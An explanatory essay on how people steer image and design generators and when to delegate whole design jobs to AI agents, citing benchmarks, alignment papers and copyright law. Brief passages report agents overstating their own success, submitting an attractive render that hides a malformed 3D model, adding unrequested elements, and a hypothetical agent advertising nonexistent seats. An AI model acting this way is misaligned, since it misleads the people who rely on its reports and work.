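Suppose the organiser draws a stick figure to show where and how the saxophonist should stand. On a 64-by-64 grid, the first dot selects one of 4,096 positions, or 12 bits. Nine more joints, each in one of 64 places relative to its neighbour, add 54 more, for a total of 66. These numbers are invented, and the organiser would accept many slightly different poses, but a ten-second drawing can still carry nearly as many bits as the rough estimate of 76 for the whole jazz prompt. A sentence giving the angle of each elbow would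 take far longer to write, and image models handle placement poorly when it is described in text.

Choosing among drafts supplies fewer bits, but the user only has to recognize what they want. One choice among eight equally likely drafts carries three bits, so fifteen such choices could in theory settle the 44 bits that the prompt left open. But if all eight drafts show a nightclub, the choice gives the system no information about the courtyard.

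*mrCAD* (McCarthy, Vaduguru and colleagues, 2025) compared drawing with writing by having pairs of people rebuild simple line designs. One person saw the target and sent instructions to the other, who could not see it and edited a shared design on a computer. In a first experiment with 100 designs, pairs who could only draw their instructions were considerably more accurate than pairs who could only write them, and about as accurate as pairs who could do both. But without text, people often redrew the entire design to correct one part, because a drawn line could mean either "add this shape" or "move that one here".

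The main collection covers 6,082 games by 1,092 pairs, who were free to mix drawing and text. Drawing appeared in 96.6 per cent of first instructions. In later rounds, people sent text alone about as often as drawing alone. One person combined them, writing that lines had to be straight and marking which lines they meant. The task favours drawing because the targets consisted only of lines, circles and arcs, with no mood to convey. Still, the same approach would suit a poster, where the organiser could sketch the band's position and then type "make the singer smile".

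### How a sketch guides a diffusion model

A text-to-image model needs a way to accept a drawing as input. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) introduced a widely known method, ControlNet, which adds a second network to an existing image model, in this case Stable Diffusion.

The user supplies a picture that contains only what the system should follow. This might be an edge map, which shows outlines, or a skeleton of dots and lines that shows a person's pose. A program can extract either from a photograph, so the organiser could photograph a friend leaning on a chair and use the pose without the friend's face and clothes or the photograph's lighting.

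A small network converts the sketch from 512 by 512 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of numbers, the format in which Stable Diffusion works. ControlNet then uses the part of the model that analyses the unfinished image, alongside a trainable copy of it. The original stays locked so that training cannot damage what it has learned. The copy receives the sketch along with the unfinished image, and at each step from noise to image, the program adds the copy's output to the original's.

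For a single block of the network, the calculation is:

y = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here x is the input to the block, c is the converted sketch, Θ is the set of locked parameters, and Θ_c is the copy's parameters. Z₁ and Z₂ are *zero convolutions*, layers whose weights all start at zero. The second term is therefore zero at first, and the model behaves exactly as it did before. The weights in Z₂ can still change during training, because the training signal for each weight depends on the number it multiplies, which is not zero. Once they have moved away from zero, the weights in Z₁ can change too.

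During training, the researchers replaced half the text prompts with blanks, which pushed the network to recognise content from the sketch itself. The model at first produced good pictures that did not match the sketches, then suddenly began to follow them, usually within 10,000 training steps. Users can also combine several guides, such as a pose and a map of distances from the camera, by adding together the outputs of the corresponding ControlNets.

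Twelve people ranked pictures that five methods had made from 20 hand-drawn sketches, with 5 as the best score. ControlNet averaged 4.28 for following the sketch, compared with 2.31 and 3.28 for two settings of an earlier method. But it did not follow its guides perfectly. In another test, the guide was a map of the regions in a scene, and a separate program produced a new map from the finished picture. The overlap between the two maps averaged 0.35, where 1 is a perfect match. The program's own errors explain part of the shortfall, since it scored only 0.58 on the original images.

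A sketch also leaves much unspecified. A circle could be a drum, a face or the moon, and Zhang and colleagues found that the model picks an interpretation when the prompt doesn't name the object. An edge map doesn't record colour. The organiser still has to describe in words what the shapes are and how the evening should feel.

### Stanford's work on shared concepts

Maneesh Agrawala, who co-wrote the ControlNet paper, now helps lead a wider project on communication between artists and models. In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Scholars Train Generative AI To Be Better Creative Collaborators* (2026), he says current models "are terrible collaborators". He gives the example of asking for a suburban single-family home and getting a modern duplex. The model can presumably draw either, but the artist cannot predict which one the prompt will produce.

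The project's aim is a set of concepts that people and models both understand. Part of the work is studying chat logs and sketches from shared creative tasks to learn how people establish such concepts with each other. Judith Fan, a psychologist on the project, co-wrote *mrCAD*, a study of this kind.

Researchers are also building new tools. A Stanford HAI article describes a version of ControlNet that separates *blocking*, the rough arrangement of a scene, from *detailing*, much as an artist begins with a loose sketch. Another tool turns a text prompt into a program that draws a three-dimensional scene. The user can read and edit the program, so they could move a chair by changing one number, without altering the rest of the scene. The evidence so far is that people communicate shapes better when they can draw, and that a model can follow a drawing reasonably well. The article reports no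 test results for either new tool, so it is not yet clear whether they help artists get closer to what they want.

### Style by example

The organiser who couldn't name the style of an old festival poster could upload a photograph of it. One image can show the colours, the thickness of the lines, the grain of the paper and the shape of the letters.

It also conveys things the organiser may not want. If the old poster shows a trumpet on a yellow background, the image alone doesn't establish whether the trumpet and the yellow belong to the style. An example can therefore be underspecified, just as a prompt can. An edge map avoids this problem by keeping only outlines, but style can't be extracted as cleanly. A second poster helps because the features the two share are more likely to be the ones the organiser likes. Some methods adapt the image model itself to a small set of the user's own pictures.

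Commercial tools differ in how much input they need from the user. According to *Steering the Creative Machines*, a commentary from March 2026, Adobe's AI Markup lets people draw on an image and attach a text instruction to the marked area. Google's marketing tool Pomelli needs only a website address, from which it infers a company's colours, fonts, tone and visual style. This leaves very little work for a café with an established look, but posters for a jazz night advertised on a school's website would take on the school's style, whether or not it suited the event.

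### Choosing among variants

Selection works even when the user has no example to show. Vafa and colleagues tested it after finding how little people gained by rewriting prompts. They recruited 500 participants online and again asked them to reproduce a picture that the model had made. Every participant began by writing a text prompt, and some then rewrote it, as in the earlier benchmark. The others could not change their prompt. Instead, in each of four rounds, they saw two variations of their current picture and either chose one or kept the picture they had.

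The model was Stable Diffusion 1.4, a small and now very old system, chosen because the researchers could get at the random noise from which it starts. They made each variation by mixing that noise, z, with fresh noise, ε:

z′ = [(1 − s)z + sε] / √(s² + (1 − s)²)

The number s sets the size of the change. A value near zero gives almost the same picture, while a value of one gives the picture the same prompt would produce from a new seed. The division keeps the overall strength of the noise constant.

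One version of the system made random changes. Another used *reinforcement learning*, in which a program tries different actions and learns which ones earn the most reward, to decide how large the change should be in each round. The training went as follows:

1. The program chose one of ten sizes, from 0.1 to 1.0, for each of the four rounds.
2. A simulated user went through the rounds with a goal picture and always chose the image closest to it, as measured by DreamSim.
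3. The reward was the gain in similarity between the first picture and the last.
4. The program updated its average reward for each size it had used in each round, then started again with a new prompt and goal.

The program chose a size by *Thompson sampling*: it drew a plausible value for each size's average reward and took the size with the highest draw. Sizes with few trials have uncertain averages, so their draws vary widely and are sometimes high enough for those sizes to be chosen. Over 60,000 simulated sessions, the program came to favour the sizes that worked best. It never used the goal picture to decide what to show, since a real system wouldn't have one.

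The final results, measured by DreamSim, were:

| How people revised the picture | Ordinary scenes: last picture better than first (%) | Ordinary scenes: average gain | Tile patterns: last picture better than first (%) | Tile patterns: average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 54.7 | 0.025 | 56.2 | 0.029 |
| Choosing among random variations | 62.0 | 0.040 | 66.8 | 0.053 |
| Choosing among variations of learned size | 74.2 | 0.053 | 70.7 | 0.072 |

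The researchers included geometric tile patterns because they are hard to describe. For both kinds of picture, selection with training achieved more than twice the average gain of rewriting the prompt, even though four choices among three options can supply at most 4 × log₂ 3, or about 6.3, bits of information. A rewritten prompt can carry far more, but only the part that the model acts on correctly helps the user.

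The advantage over rewriting is statistically clear. How much of it comes from the training is less certain, because the figures of 62.0 and 74.2 per cent each have a standard error of about five points. The program also learned only which of ten sizes to use in each of four rounds, and had no information about the user's tastes.

Part of the advantage of choosing among variations may come from the rules of the test. People who chose among variations could keep a picture they liked, and they saw up to nine pictures. People who rewrote their prompts saw five, and the comparison used the fifth even if an earlier one was better. It would have been fairer to let them submit their favourite. A current model would also respond better to rewritten text than Stable Diffusion 1.4 did, so the gap might be smaller today.

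This kind of selection is also limited, because the variations use the same prompt and differ only in their noise. If the jazz prompt rarely produces a courtyard, the organiser may never see one to choose.

### Naming the dimensions

A system can offer a wider choice if it first works out how the options might differ. *Luminate* (Suh, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a writing tool that works this way. In the paper's example, a user asks for a story about a rabbit. An ordinary chatbot might write about Flora, a curious rabbit who has an adventure underground. The user then asks for a shy rabbit instead. Further versions feature shy rabbits, and the user may never consider a different genre or a more complicated plot.

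Given a story prompt, Luminate first has a language model list dimensions along which the stories could vary, such as genre, setting, tone and plot complexity, with several values for each. It combines these values with the original prompt to generate many stories, which the user can arrange along one or two of the dimensions. Someone might put genre on one axis and tone on the other, then look at stories that combine the two in an unfamiliar way. Five dimensions with four values each give 1,024 combinations, so a user can pick one with five clicks, which supply up to ten bits of information.

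The list helps because people find it hard to write one themselves. Suh and colleagues cite earlier research in which even experts struggled to name the dimensions of problems in their own field. They concluded from a study with 14 professional writers that the tool could prevent fixation on one idea. But the list, like the options in a clarifying question, contains only what the language model generates.

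*Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to user interfaces. It sorted the contents of 907 pieces of prompting advice and example prompts from six design services into four levels. *Product* covers what the interface is for and who will use it. *Design system* covers style, colour, type and mood. *Feature* covers what each screen does and contains, and *component* covers individual parts such as buttons.

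Users of the system fill in whichever fields they care about, or write an ordinary prompt that GPT-5 sorts into fields. Another model, Vercel's v0, builds the interface. GPT-5 then examines the code and a screenshot and adds the decisions the user didn't make, so someone who asked for a "playful" design can see that this became gradients and rounded corners. The system also flags conflicts, for example between "minimalist" and "information-dense". When the user edits a field, the system sends v0 the existing code and an exact description of what changed.

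Fourteen designers, engineers and product managers used this system and a chat interface with the same underlying model. They rated both on seven-point scales:

| Question | Chat | Named fields |
|---|---|---|
| Could I express what I wanted? | 4.64 | 5.93 |
| Could I understand the result? | 3.86 | 5.93 |
| Was it easy to change? | 3.71 | 6.00 |
| Did I feel in control? | 3.86 | 5.64 |
| Did the result match my goal? | 4.86 | 5.64 |

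The improvement was smallest for how well the results matched people's goals. People felt much more in control, but thought the results were only somewhat better. Park and colleagues did not compare the finished interfaces independently, so it is unclear whether the designs improved. Still, nine participants said the fields helped them keep a change in one place, and five complained that the chat version changed things they hadn't mentioned, such as the buttons at the bottom of a page when they had asked about the top.

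### Learning what one person likes

A user's choices could also help with later requests if the system remembered them. *POET* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines this kind of memory with a way of finding an image model's defaults. The system makes ten pictures from a prompt, then searches for a string of words that matches all ten, using a network that scores how well text fits an image. For "An ancient artist is composing a piece of work", it found "considering experienced beard apostle writing". The model had drawn old bearded men writing, although the prompt specified neither the beard nor the writing.

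A language model then varies those features, perhaps to a young sculptor or an Egyptian woman. A filter keeps the versions whose pictures fit the original request but not the discovered defaults. On a diversity scale from 0 to 1, pictures from ordinary prompts scored 0.24. Varying the prompt without looking for defaults raised the score to 0.41, and looking for them first raised it to 0.48.

Users rate each set and pick their favourite and least favourite pictures so that the system can learn their preferences. A language model describes what the favourites have in common. The system stores this description in a written profile, along with the user's ratings and revised prompts, and includes the profile with later requests. The method does not require retraining the image model.

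Twenty-eight people from American college campuses tried POET on an advertisement, a tourist poster, a game character and an apartment interior. Without personalisation, they needed 0.86 fewer rounds with POET than with the ordinary model, a difference that was not statistically significant at the usual threshold. They also rated POET's pictures 0.6 points higher out of 7. When both systems were personalised, they needed 1.35 fewer rounds with POET and rated its pictures 0.65 points higher, and both differences were significant.

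Both systems behind the second result learned from the user, so the difference between them comes from POET's added variety and not from the learning. The two stages also used different tasks, so it is hard to work out the effect of personalisation by comparing them. The study gives stronger evidence that seeing varied options helps people than that a profile of their tastes does.

Many participants began without firm requirements and developed them as they looked. One was pleased to see coffee drinkers of different ages, then immediately wanted different places as well. A profile has to be updated as requirements change. It also has to separate lasting tastes from the needs of one job, since an organiser who chose muted colours for a jazz poster may want bright ones for a children's party.

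### Effort, skill and early favourites

All of these methods take more work than a one-line prompt, because the organiser has to find a reference, draw a figure or compare drafts. Some participants in Park and colleagues' study had trouble telling "design style" from "visual mood", and others found that long descriptions lost nuance when the system divided them into fields.

The effort of choosing depends heavily on the medium. Anyone can look over eight posters in a few seconds, but eight stories of 1,500 words come to 12,000 words, which takes most of an hour to read. In both cases, picking one of the eight conveys only three bits of information. Summaries make the comparison quicker, but they leave out the sentences that might have decided it.

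More precise methods also give skilled users better results. *Steering the Creative Machines* argues that tools for professionals work best for people who have clear visual opinions and can express them, while tools like Pomelli don't require any. A model that follows a sketch closely also reproduces its mistakes, so a badly proportioned stick figure may produce a badly proportioned saxophonist. If the pose is extracted from a photograph instead, the organiser doesn't need to draw well but still has to know which pose would look good.

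Selection has another risk for people who are still deciding what they want. Each set of options builds on the previous choice, so an organiser who picks the most attractive nightclub in the first round may spend the remaining rounds choosing between nightclubs. Unlike Vafa and colleagues' participants, who could see when a picture led away from their goal, the organiser has no target to check against. It would be safer to compare a few very different settings first, and to choose the saxophonist only once one setting is clearly the best.

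## Handing a whole design job to an AI system

Suppose the organiser stops comparing drafts and asks an agent for all the publicity: a poster, a flyer, a web page and a short video. The agent chooses a nightclub photograph for the poster, takes the flyer's colours from it, builds the web page around those colours and cuts the video to match. Each step makes sense given the previous one. But the organiser sees the work only when it is all finished, and by then the courtyard is missing from all four pieces, not just the poster.

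### How small errors add up

The rough model of the jazz poster had forty decisions. Suppose all forty matter to the organiser, and the system matches the organiser's wish on each one independently with probability q. The chance that it matches all forty is then q⁴⁰.

| Chance of matching each decision | Chance that all forty match | Average number wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 13% | 2 |
| 98% | 45% | 0.8 |
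| 99% | 67% | 0.4 |
| 99.7% | 89% | 0.1 |

If the agent has a 95 per cent chance of getting each of 40 decisions right, it gets 38 right on average, but it gets all 40 right on only about one poster in eight. Getting every decision right is a demanding standard, since most people will accept a typeface they wouldn't have chosen. They are less likely to accept a wrong address, so it matters a great deal which decisions are wrong.

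### What an early review saves

Now suppose that a wrong choice spoils everything the agent builds on it. At each review, the organiser spots the earliest mistake and states the right choice, and the agent remakes that decision and the ones after it, up to the point of the review. If the agent makes n decisions between reviews and gets each one wrong with probability p, the expected number of remade decisions is:

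p · n(n + 1) / 2

A mistake at decision k of n means remaking that decision and all the later ones, n − k + 1 in total. Each decision has probability p of being such a mistake. If p is 0.05 and the only review comes after all forty decisions, the agent remakes 41 decisions on average. With a review after every ten, it remakes 11. The agent makes an average of two mistakes that need correcting in either case, but each one leads to between five and six remade decisions on average instead of about twenty.

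The three extra reviews save 30 remade decisions, so they are worthwhile if one review is less of a burden on the organiser than ten remade decisions. If a review is as much of a burden as r remade decisions, the best interval between reviews is about √(2r/p). With p at 0.05, the interval is ten when r is 2.5 and forty when r is 40. An AI system remakes decisions easily, so r can be large. If a poster takes two minutes to generate, the organiser may reasonably look only at the end, but earlier reviews make more sense for a video that takes all day.

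### Why errors come together

Real decisions depend on one another. Suppose the agent understands what kind of evening this is nine times out of ten, and then matches each decision with probability 0.99. When it misunderstands, it matches each with probability 0.59. The average is still 95 per cent, but all forty decisions now match about 60 per cent of the time instead of 13 per cent. When the agent misunderstands the evening, it typically gets about 16 decisions wrong. Assuming independence therefore overestimates how often a poster contains a mistake, and underestimates how many mistakes a bad poster has. It also makes it easy to miss the easiest remedy, which is to check the agent's understanding of the evening first.

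Some evidence of this clustering comes from web design. For *Asuka-Bench*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents short requests for 50 websites, such as a shop with a product list, a cart and user accounts, but withheld a detailed specification. Another agent tested each site in a browser, and a language model playing the user reported the failures. GPT-5.4's first versions passed 56.6 per cent of the tests, weighted by difficulty, and its third versions passed 90.1 per cent, with 52 per cent of its sites passing every test. If failures at that rate had been independent, only about 19 per cent of sites would have passed every test, given an average of 15.7 tests per site, so the failures must have been concentrated in some of the sites.

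The benchmark contributes to this pattern because it skips any test that depends on something that has already failed. For example, it doesn't test the price shown in a shopping cart if the cart doesn't work. Reporting only the underlying failures raised the share of failures that agents fixed by an average of 10.5 percentage points. An organiser who tells the agent about the missing courtyard before mentioning the lamp colours follows the same principle. However, the simulated user could check the work against a full specification, and few organisers review a draft that thoroughly.

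### What agents do when information is missing

An agent that works alone for an hour needs to notice gaps in its instructions. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, tested this by removing information from long tasks that agents could otherwise do. Their method has three steps:

1. A language model picks out pieces of information in the instructions and sorts them into goals, constraints, inputs and context.
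2. It deletes one or more of them, or replaces them with something vague or generic.
3. Agents attempt the altered task several times. If they always fail, the missing piece is *outcome-critical*. If the results vary, it is *divergent*, and if the agents reliably succeed anyway, it is *benign*.

One task includes the exact colour code for a spreadsheet's sky-blue header and a requirement that every value be horizontally centred. In the vague version, the header should be "a specific shade of blue".

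The final collection has 285 tasks in office work, programming and the use of software tools, each altered by deleting parts of the instructions. In some runs, the agents could question a simulated user who had the original instructions and answered only about the missing parts. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, averaged across models.

| Type of task | Complete instructions (%) | Information missing (%) | Missing, but the agent could ask (%) |
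|---|---|---|---|
| Using software tools | 96 | 44 | 73 |
| Office work | 66 | 30 | 37 |
| Programming | 91 | 73 | 79 |

The drop is partly due to selection, because Pu and colleagues chose the mix of altered tasks after seeing which ones made agents fail. In the first row, half the tasks are outcome-critical. The recovery is more informative. The agents usually did not return to their original level, even with a user available who knew every missing detail.

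The agents also differed greatly in how often they asked questions. Depending on the type of task, GPT-5.2 asked the user questions in 81 to 97 per cent of its attempts, and Gemini 3 Flash did so in 0 to 50 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 266 questions in 300 attempts when a note described the user as sitting beside the agent and waiting to help, but 124 when the note described a busy executive. The benefit from asking also fell, from 25.6 to 16.7 percentage points of partial progress. The agents asked more often when the gap was outcome-critical, so they had some sense of which gaps mattered.

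Vague wording caused more trouble than deleted wording. In a separate test on office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time after deletions and 19.2 per cent after vague replacements. Pu and colleagues suggest that a phrase like "the file" leads an agent to assume it knows which file is meant, whereas a missing phrase may make it notice that information is missing. "Warm and inviting" could have the same effect as "the file", because an agent can act on it even though it leaves most of the design undecided.

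*InteractWeb-Bench* (2026) reports that website agents tend to treat incomplete requests as complete and start building. Stronger models finished more of the work but also added more elements that nobody had requested. Some of those additions may be welcome in a design job.

### Agents given creative briefs

The best test of delegation would be to give agents real briefs and have the people who commissioned the work decide whether to accept it. None of the studies here does both, but several come close to doing one or the other.

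*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) has the most realistic briefs. It uses 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, graphic design and game development. A professional had already completed each one; the median time was 11.5 hours and the median price $200. Trained evaluators compared the AI agent's work with the professional's and decided whether a "reasonable client" would accept it. They agreed with each other more than 94 per cent of the time.

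At first, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8 per cent for Anthropic's Fable 5, 8.3 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the figure for Fable 5 as 16.1 per cent in July. The rise was rapid, but about five in six of Fable 5's projects still fell below the standard. One brief asked for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company and supplied only a recorded voiceover. Fable 5's animation was smoother than earlier models', but the Center would not accept it as finished work.

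In this test, agents' success rate stayed flat or rose slightly as the time a professional had needed increased. If errors simply accumulated, agents should have done worse on longer jobs, so the result is evidence against using a professional's hours to measure how many chances an agent has to go wrong. It doesn't rule out that errors accumulate, because long and short projects differ in kind. Agents can finish some digital art in minutes that takes a person hours, yet fail to transcribe a short piece of music.

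The Index also leaves out much of the difficulty of a short prompt. Mazeika and colleagues made sure that the brief and files contained enough information to finish the job, and excluded projects that required human interaction. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in this and similar tests are so well defined and self-contained that even a high score would not show that AI could take over a profession from start to finish.

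*DRAFT-Bench* (Pan and Wang, 2026) tests AI systems on design work in which the client responds along the way. It uses 35 briefs, written or adapted by Pan and Wang, for 43 assignments with scripted feedback. GPT-6 Astra finished all 43, while Claude Opus 5.5 finished 35 and ran out of time on the other eight. On the 28 main assignments that both finished, the output always passed the checks on the files themselves, but an AI judge found at least one violated requirement in 11 of Astra's outputs and 5 of Claude's. No human expert has confirmed these judgements, and only Astra had an image generator, so the figures are not a fair ranking of the two models.

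One packaging brief asked for five product versions once the client had picked a direction. In a scripted reply, the client picked one and asked for a different lime green. Astra revised its sample of two products, while Claude delivered all five. Pan and Wang leave open which was right, because the agents had also been told to make only the requested change. A human designer would probably have sent the client a short message to ask.

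Someone other than the client may be able to check the work but not to say whether the client will like it. In *The Human Creativity Benchmark* (Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues, 2026), 28 creative professionals judged AI-made websites, apps, advertisements, brand images and videos. They agreed more about whether the work followed the prompt than about its visual appeal. One reviewer compared an advertisement to luxury fashion photography, and another thought it looked cheap. An agency checking the jazz poster could catch the misspelt "Friday", but it could not tell whether this organiser wants a courtyard or a nightclub.

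In *VibeJam* (2026), five computer science students used a coding agent to recreate simple games such as snake, working until they were satisfied, which took between 15 minutes and an hour. The students judged their own games, which were rated more enjoyable, creative and well styled than those the agents made alone. The study is tiny, used the now old GPT-4.1, and assigned the games, so it offers only weak support for staying involved in the design.

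### Whether an agent can review its own work

The organiser cannot leave the reviews to the agents as well, because agents do not judge their own output reliably. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were usually too optimistic about their work, and that adding a second agent as a critic improved the results. But an automated judge tuned on earlier models rated 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8 per cent of Opus 4.8's acceptable, while human evaluators accepted 6.3 and 8.3 per cent respectively. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could still help an agent choose the better of two drafts.

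An agent's report of success is even weaker evidence. Pan and Wang describe an earlier test in which researchers deleted the finished images from one job and, in another, replaced an edited picture with the unedited original, but left the agent's account of its success in place. The automated judge gave both jobs 5 out of 5. A revised judge that looked only at the files gave them 0 and 1.

### Incomplete contracts and uncertain machines

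The field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has studied delegation more generally. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Gillian Hadfield compare the goal a designer gives a machine to a contract. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every situation, which is true of nearly all contracts. In one example, a robot rewarded for carrying boxes across a room knocks over a vase because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. A human worker would walk around the vase, because law, custom and common sense supply the terms missing from the worker's contract, but the robot has no access to these.

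The comparison fits a design brief well, since the organiser never says to keep another venue's logo off the poster. It fits current systems less well than it fits the robot, because a model trained on a vast amount of human work has absorbed many such conventions as defaults. Those defaults still cover only general customs, not the customs of this street.

A different approach has the machine treat the goal itself as uncertain. In an *assistance game*, which Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced as *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a person and a machine both try to maximise the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The machine has to learn it from what the person does. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), they showed why such a machine would let a person stop it. If U is the unknown value of an action, and stopping is worth zero, then:

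E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of letting a person who judges correctly decide, and the right side is the best the machine can do alone.

Suppose an agent is about to order 200 printed posters, and the poster has a 0.8 probability of being right. The order is worth 10 to the organiser if the poster is right and −30 if it is wrong. Ordering at once is worth 2 on average, so an agent acting alone would go ahead. Showing the organiser the poster first is worth 8, because the organiser cancels the bad orders. The gain is the value of information again, but here the agent shows a finished poster instead of asking a question. If the organiser notices a bad poster only half the time, the value of showing it first falls to 5. The case for human review therefore depends on how well the human can review and on the agent being uncertain, since an agent that was sure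 the nightclub was right would see no reason to ask.

### Wishes and their consequences

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a device called the Outcome Pump, which resets time until a specified outcome happens. A user whose mother is trapped in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre. The building explodes and throws her body clear. Adding conditions, such as that she must be alive, rules out only some of the terrible ways to grant the wish. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless the device shares the user's values, because a short description leaves out nearly everything the user cares about.

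The argument partly applies to prompts, because a longer list of conditions still can't replace a shared sense of what matters. But the Outcome Pump searches every possible future, while an image model makes something that resembles what people have made before. Its mistakes are usually conventional, such as another saxophonist. The organiser can also look at a bad poster and delete it, whereas in Yudkowsky's story a falling beam kills the wisher before they can press the device's button for regretting a wish.

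This reassurance is weaker when the result is hard to inspect. One Remote Labor Index project asked for a redesigned bathroom, with a floor plan and photorealistic renders. GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have been pleased. The comparison with wishes is also closer when an agent acts in the world. An agent trying to sell as many tickets as possible might advertise seats that the courtyard doesn't have, and deleting the advertisement afterwards would not satisfy the people who had bought them.

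### The case for unpredictability

So far, any departure from the organiser's wish has counted as an error. At the 2024 International Conference on Computational Creativity, Hauhio, in *Enhancing Human Creativity with Aptly Uncontrollable Generative AI*, argued that some departures help. Call the set of outputs from a session A, the ones that fit the user's goal C, and the ones good enough to use V. Hauhio's *meaningful control coefficient* is the share that meet both conditions:

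|A ∩ C ∩ V| / |A|

Suppose the organiser generates 20 posters, of which 12 fit the goal, 10 are good enough to use, and 8 are both. The coefficient is 0.4. The other two good posters don't fit the goal, but the organiser may decide to change the goal after seeing one of them, which is made only of lettering. A tool that made only posters that fit the goal would never have produced it. Because the organiser would have no influence over a completely uncontrollable tool, Hauhio recommends tools that are "aptly uncontrollable", which users can guide but which still surprise them.

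The paper is theoretical and doesn't measure how much unpredictability is best. It also supports delegation less than it may seem to, because a surprise helps only if the user sees it, recognises its value and can take the work in a new direction. An agent working alone may discard the lettering poster because it doesn't fit the brief. If it delivers that poster with a matching flyer and web page, the organiser has only one surprise and no others to compare it with.

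Gallotta, Liapis and Yannakakis (2026), researchers in the same field, argue more firmly against full automation in *Assistance, Not Usurpation*. They think language models should be semi-autonomous partners that offer alternatives while people keep the final decision. They cite research in which people preferred explicit control for exploratory tasks, and other work in which people's ideas became less original after they had used AI. They also claim that predicting the next word puts an "insurmountable" limit on novelty, but the evidence on repetitive output doesn't support a claim that strong. Their strongest argument is that requirements emerging during the work can't guide an agent that has already finished it.

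### Why people delegate to designers

Clients have always given designers short briefs, and many are happy with the result. The tree-care company didn't supply a storyboard for its advertisement. If a few sentences are enough for a human designer, it seems unreasonable to object when an AI system gets no more.

But the designer has more to go on than the brief. A client who has chosen a designer from a portfolio has already settled much of the style. The designer can call the client about the courtyard, show a rough sketch on the second day, and remember what the client disliked last time. Designers also have a reputation to lose, which gives them a reason to ask before taking a risk. An AI system can have some of these advantages if the user supplies references and the product asks questions, keeps a profile and shows drafts. A system that works for an hour from a one-line prompt without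 contacting the user has almost none of them.

Clients seem to distinguish between using AI and leaving everything to it. In a survey of freelance clients reported in *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), 81.25 per cent encouraged some use of AI, but only 4.69 per cent favoured automating the work entirely. The percentages fit a sample of 64 people, which would make 4.69 per cent three clients. The survey also covered freelance work in general, not just design, and preferences may change as agents improve.

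### When delegation is reasonable

Suppose the organiser lets an agent try first and, if the result is bad, makes the poster the slower way with close supervision. Supervised work costs h, and for simplicity always succeeds. The agent's attempt costs g to make and v to inspect, and is acceptable with probability a. The organiser catches a bad result with probability d, and an uncaught one causes a loss L. Delegating first is cheaper on average if:

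g + v + (1 − a)[d·h + (1 − d)L] < h

If the organiser catches every bad result, this reduces to g + v < a·h. If a poster takes three minutes to generate and inspect, and the alternative is an hour of supervised work, delegation saves time if the agent succeeds on more than 5 per cent of attempts. The 13 per cent chance of a perfect match from the start of this section would be enough. Delegation can therefore be worthwhile despite a low success rate when attempts are quick and failures are obvious.

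The more an attempt costs, the more likely it must be to succeed for the client to save money. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. At a success rate of 15.8 per cent, a client who spent the full amount would save money only if the supervised alternative cost more than about $950, even if checking the work were free. The projects in the Index cost about $633 on average. Most of the agent's attempts cost less than the limit, so the true threshold is probably lower, but it will vary with the type of job.

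Missed errors quickly change the result. Suppose half the agent's posters are acceptable, the organiser catches 90 per cent of the bad ones, and an uncaught mistake is equivalent to losing ten hours because 200 copies have the wrong address. With the other figures unchanged, the two sides of the inequality are equal, so delegation saves nothing. Raising the detection rate to 95 per cent cuts the expected time from 60 minutes to 46.5. The organiser may achieve that by spending ten seconds reading the address aloud before printing.

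For the whole publicity job, the organiser could give the agent the time, address and price as fixed facts, approve one picture of the courtyard, and let the agent make the flyer, web page and video. The agent should check with the organiser before printing, publishing or buying anything. The organiser then reviews the work where an early mistake would spread or a late one would be hard to undo, and the agent makes dozens of smaller decisions itself.

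The inequality treats the organiser's own work as a burden. Someone who enjoys making posters, or who wants to work out what the evening should look like by drafting them, may value that work more than the time it takes. Then h is zero or negative, and delegation isn't worthwhile however accurate the agent becomes.

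## Who is the author when the system makes most of the choices

An organiser who leaves the poster's design to an agent may end up with a picture that anyone is free to copy. Copyright lets an author stop other people from copying or distributing a work, so it matters whether a picture made from a prompt has an author. To decide that, lawyers have had to work out how much a prompt controls the result.

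### What the law asks of an author

In the United States, copyright covers expression but not ideas. Anyone may draw a jazz band in a courtyard, but they may not copy somebody else's drawing of one. The author has to be a human who contributed at least a little creativity. In a 1991 case, the Supreme Court called the required amount "extremely low" and held that hard work alone earns no protection.

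The rulings closest to prompting concern people who had someone else make a work for them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 2* (2025) cites several. In one, an organisation that commissioned a sculpture did not become an author by giving the artist detailed directions. In another, a man who told a printer exactly how to combine a set of maps was an author, because the printer only had to carry out his design mechanically.

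An organiser who types out a finished poem and asks for it in blue letters is like the man with the maps. One who asks for "a poem about jazz" is more like the people who commissioned the sculpture, because the system picks the rhymes and nearly all the words.

### Why the Copyright Office rejects prompts alone

The Office concluded in its January 2025 report that prompts alone do not give users enough control to be authors, at least with the technology then generally available. It had received more than 10,000 comments, about half of them on this subject.

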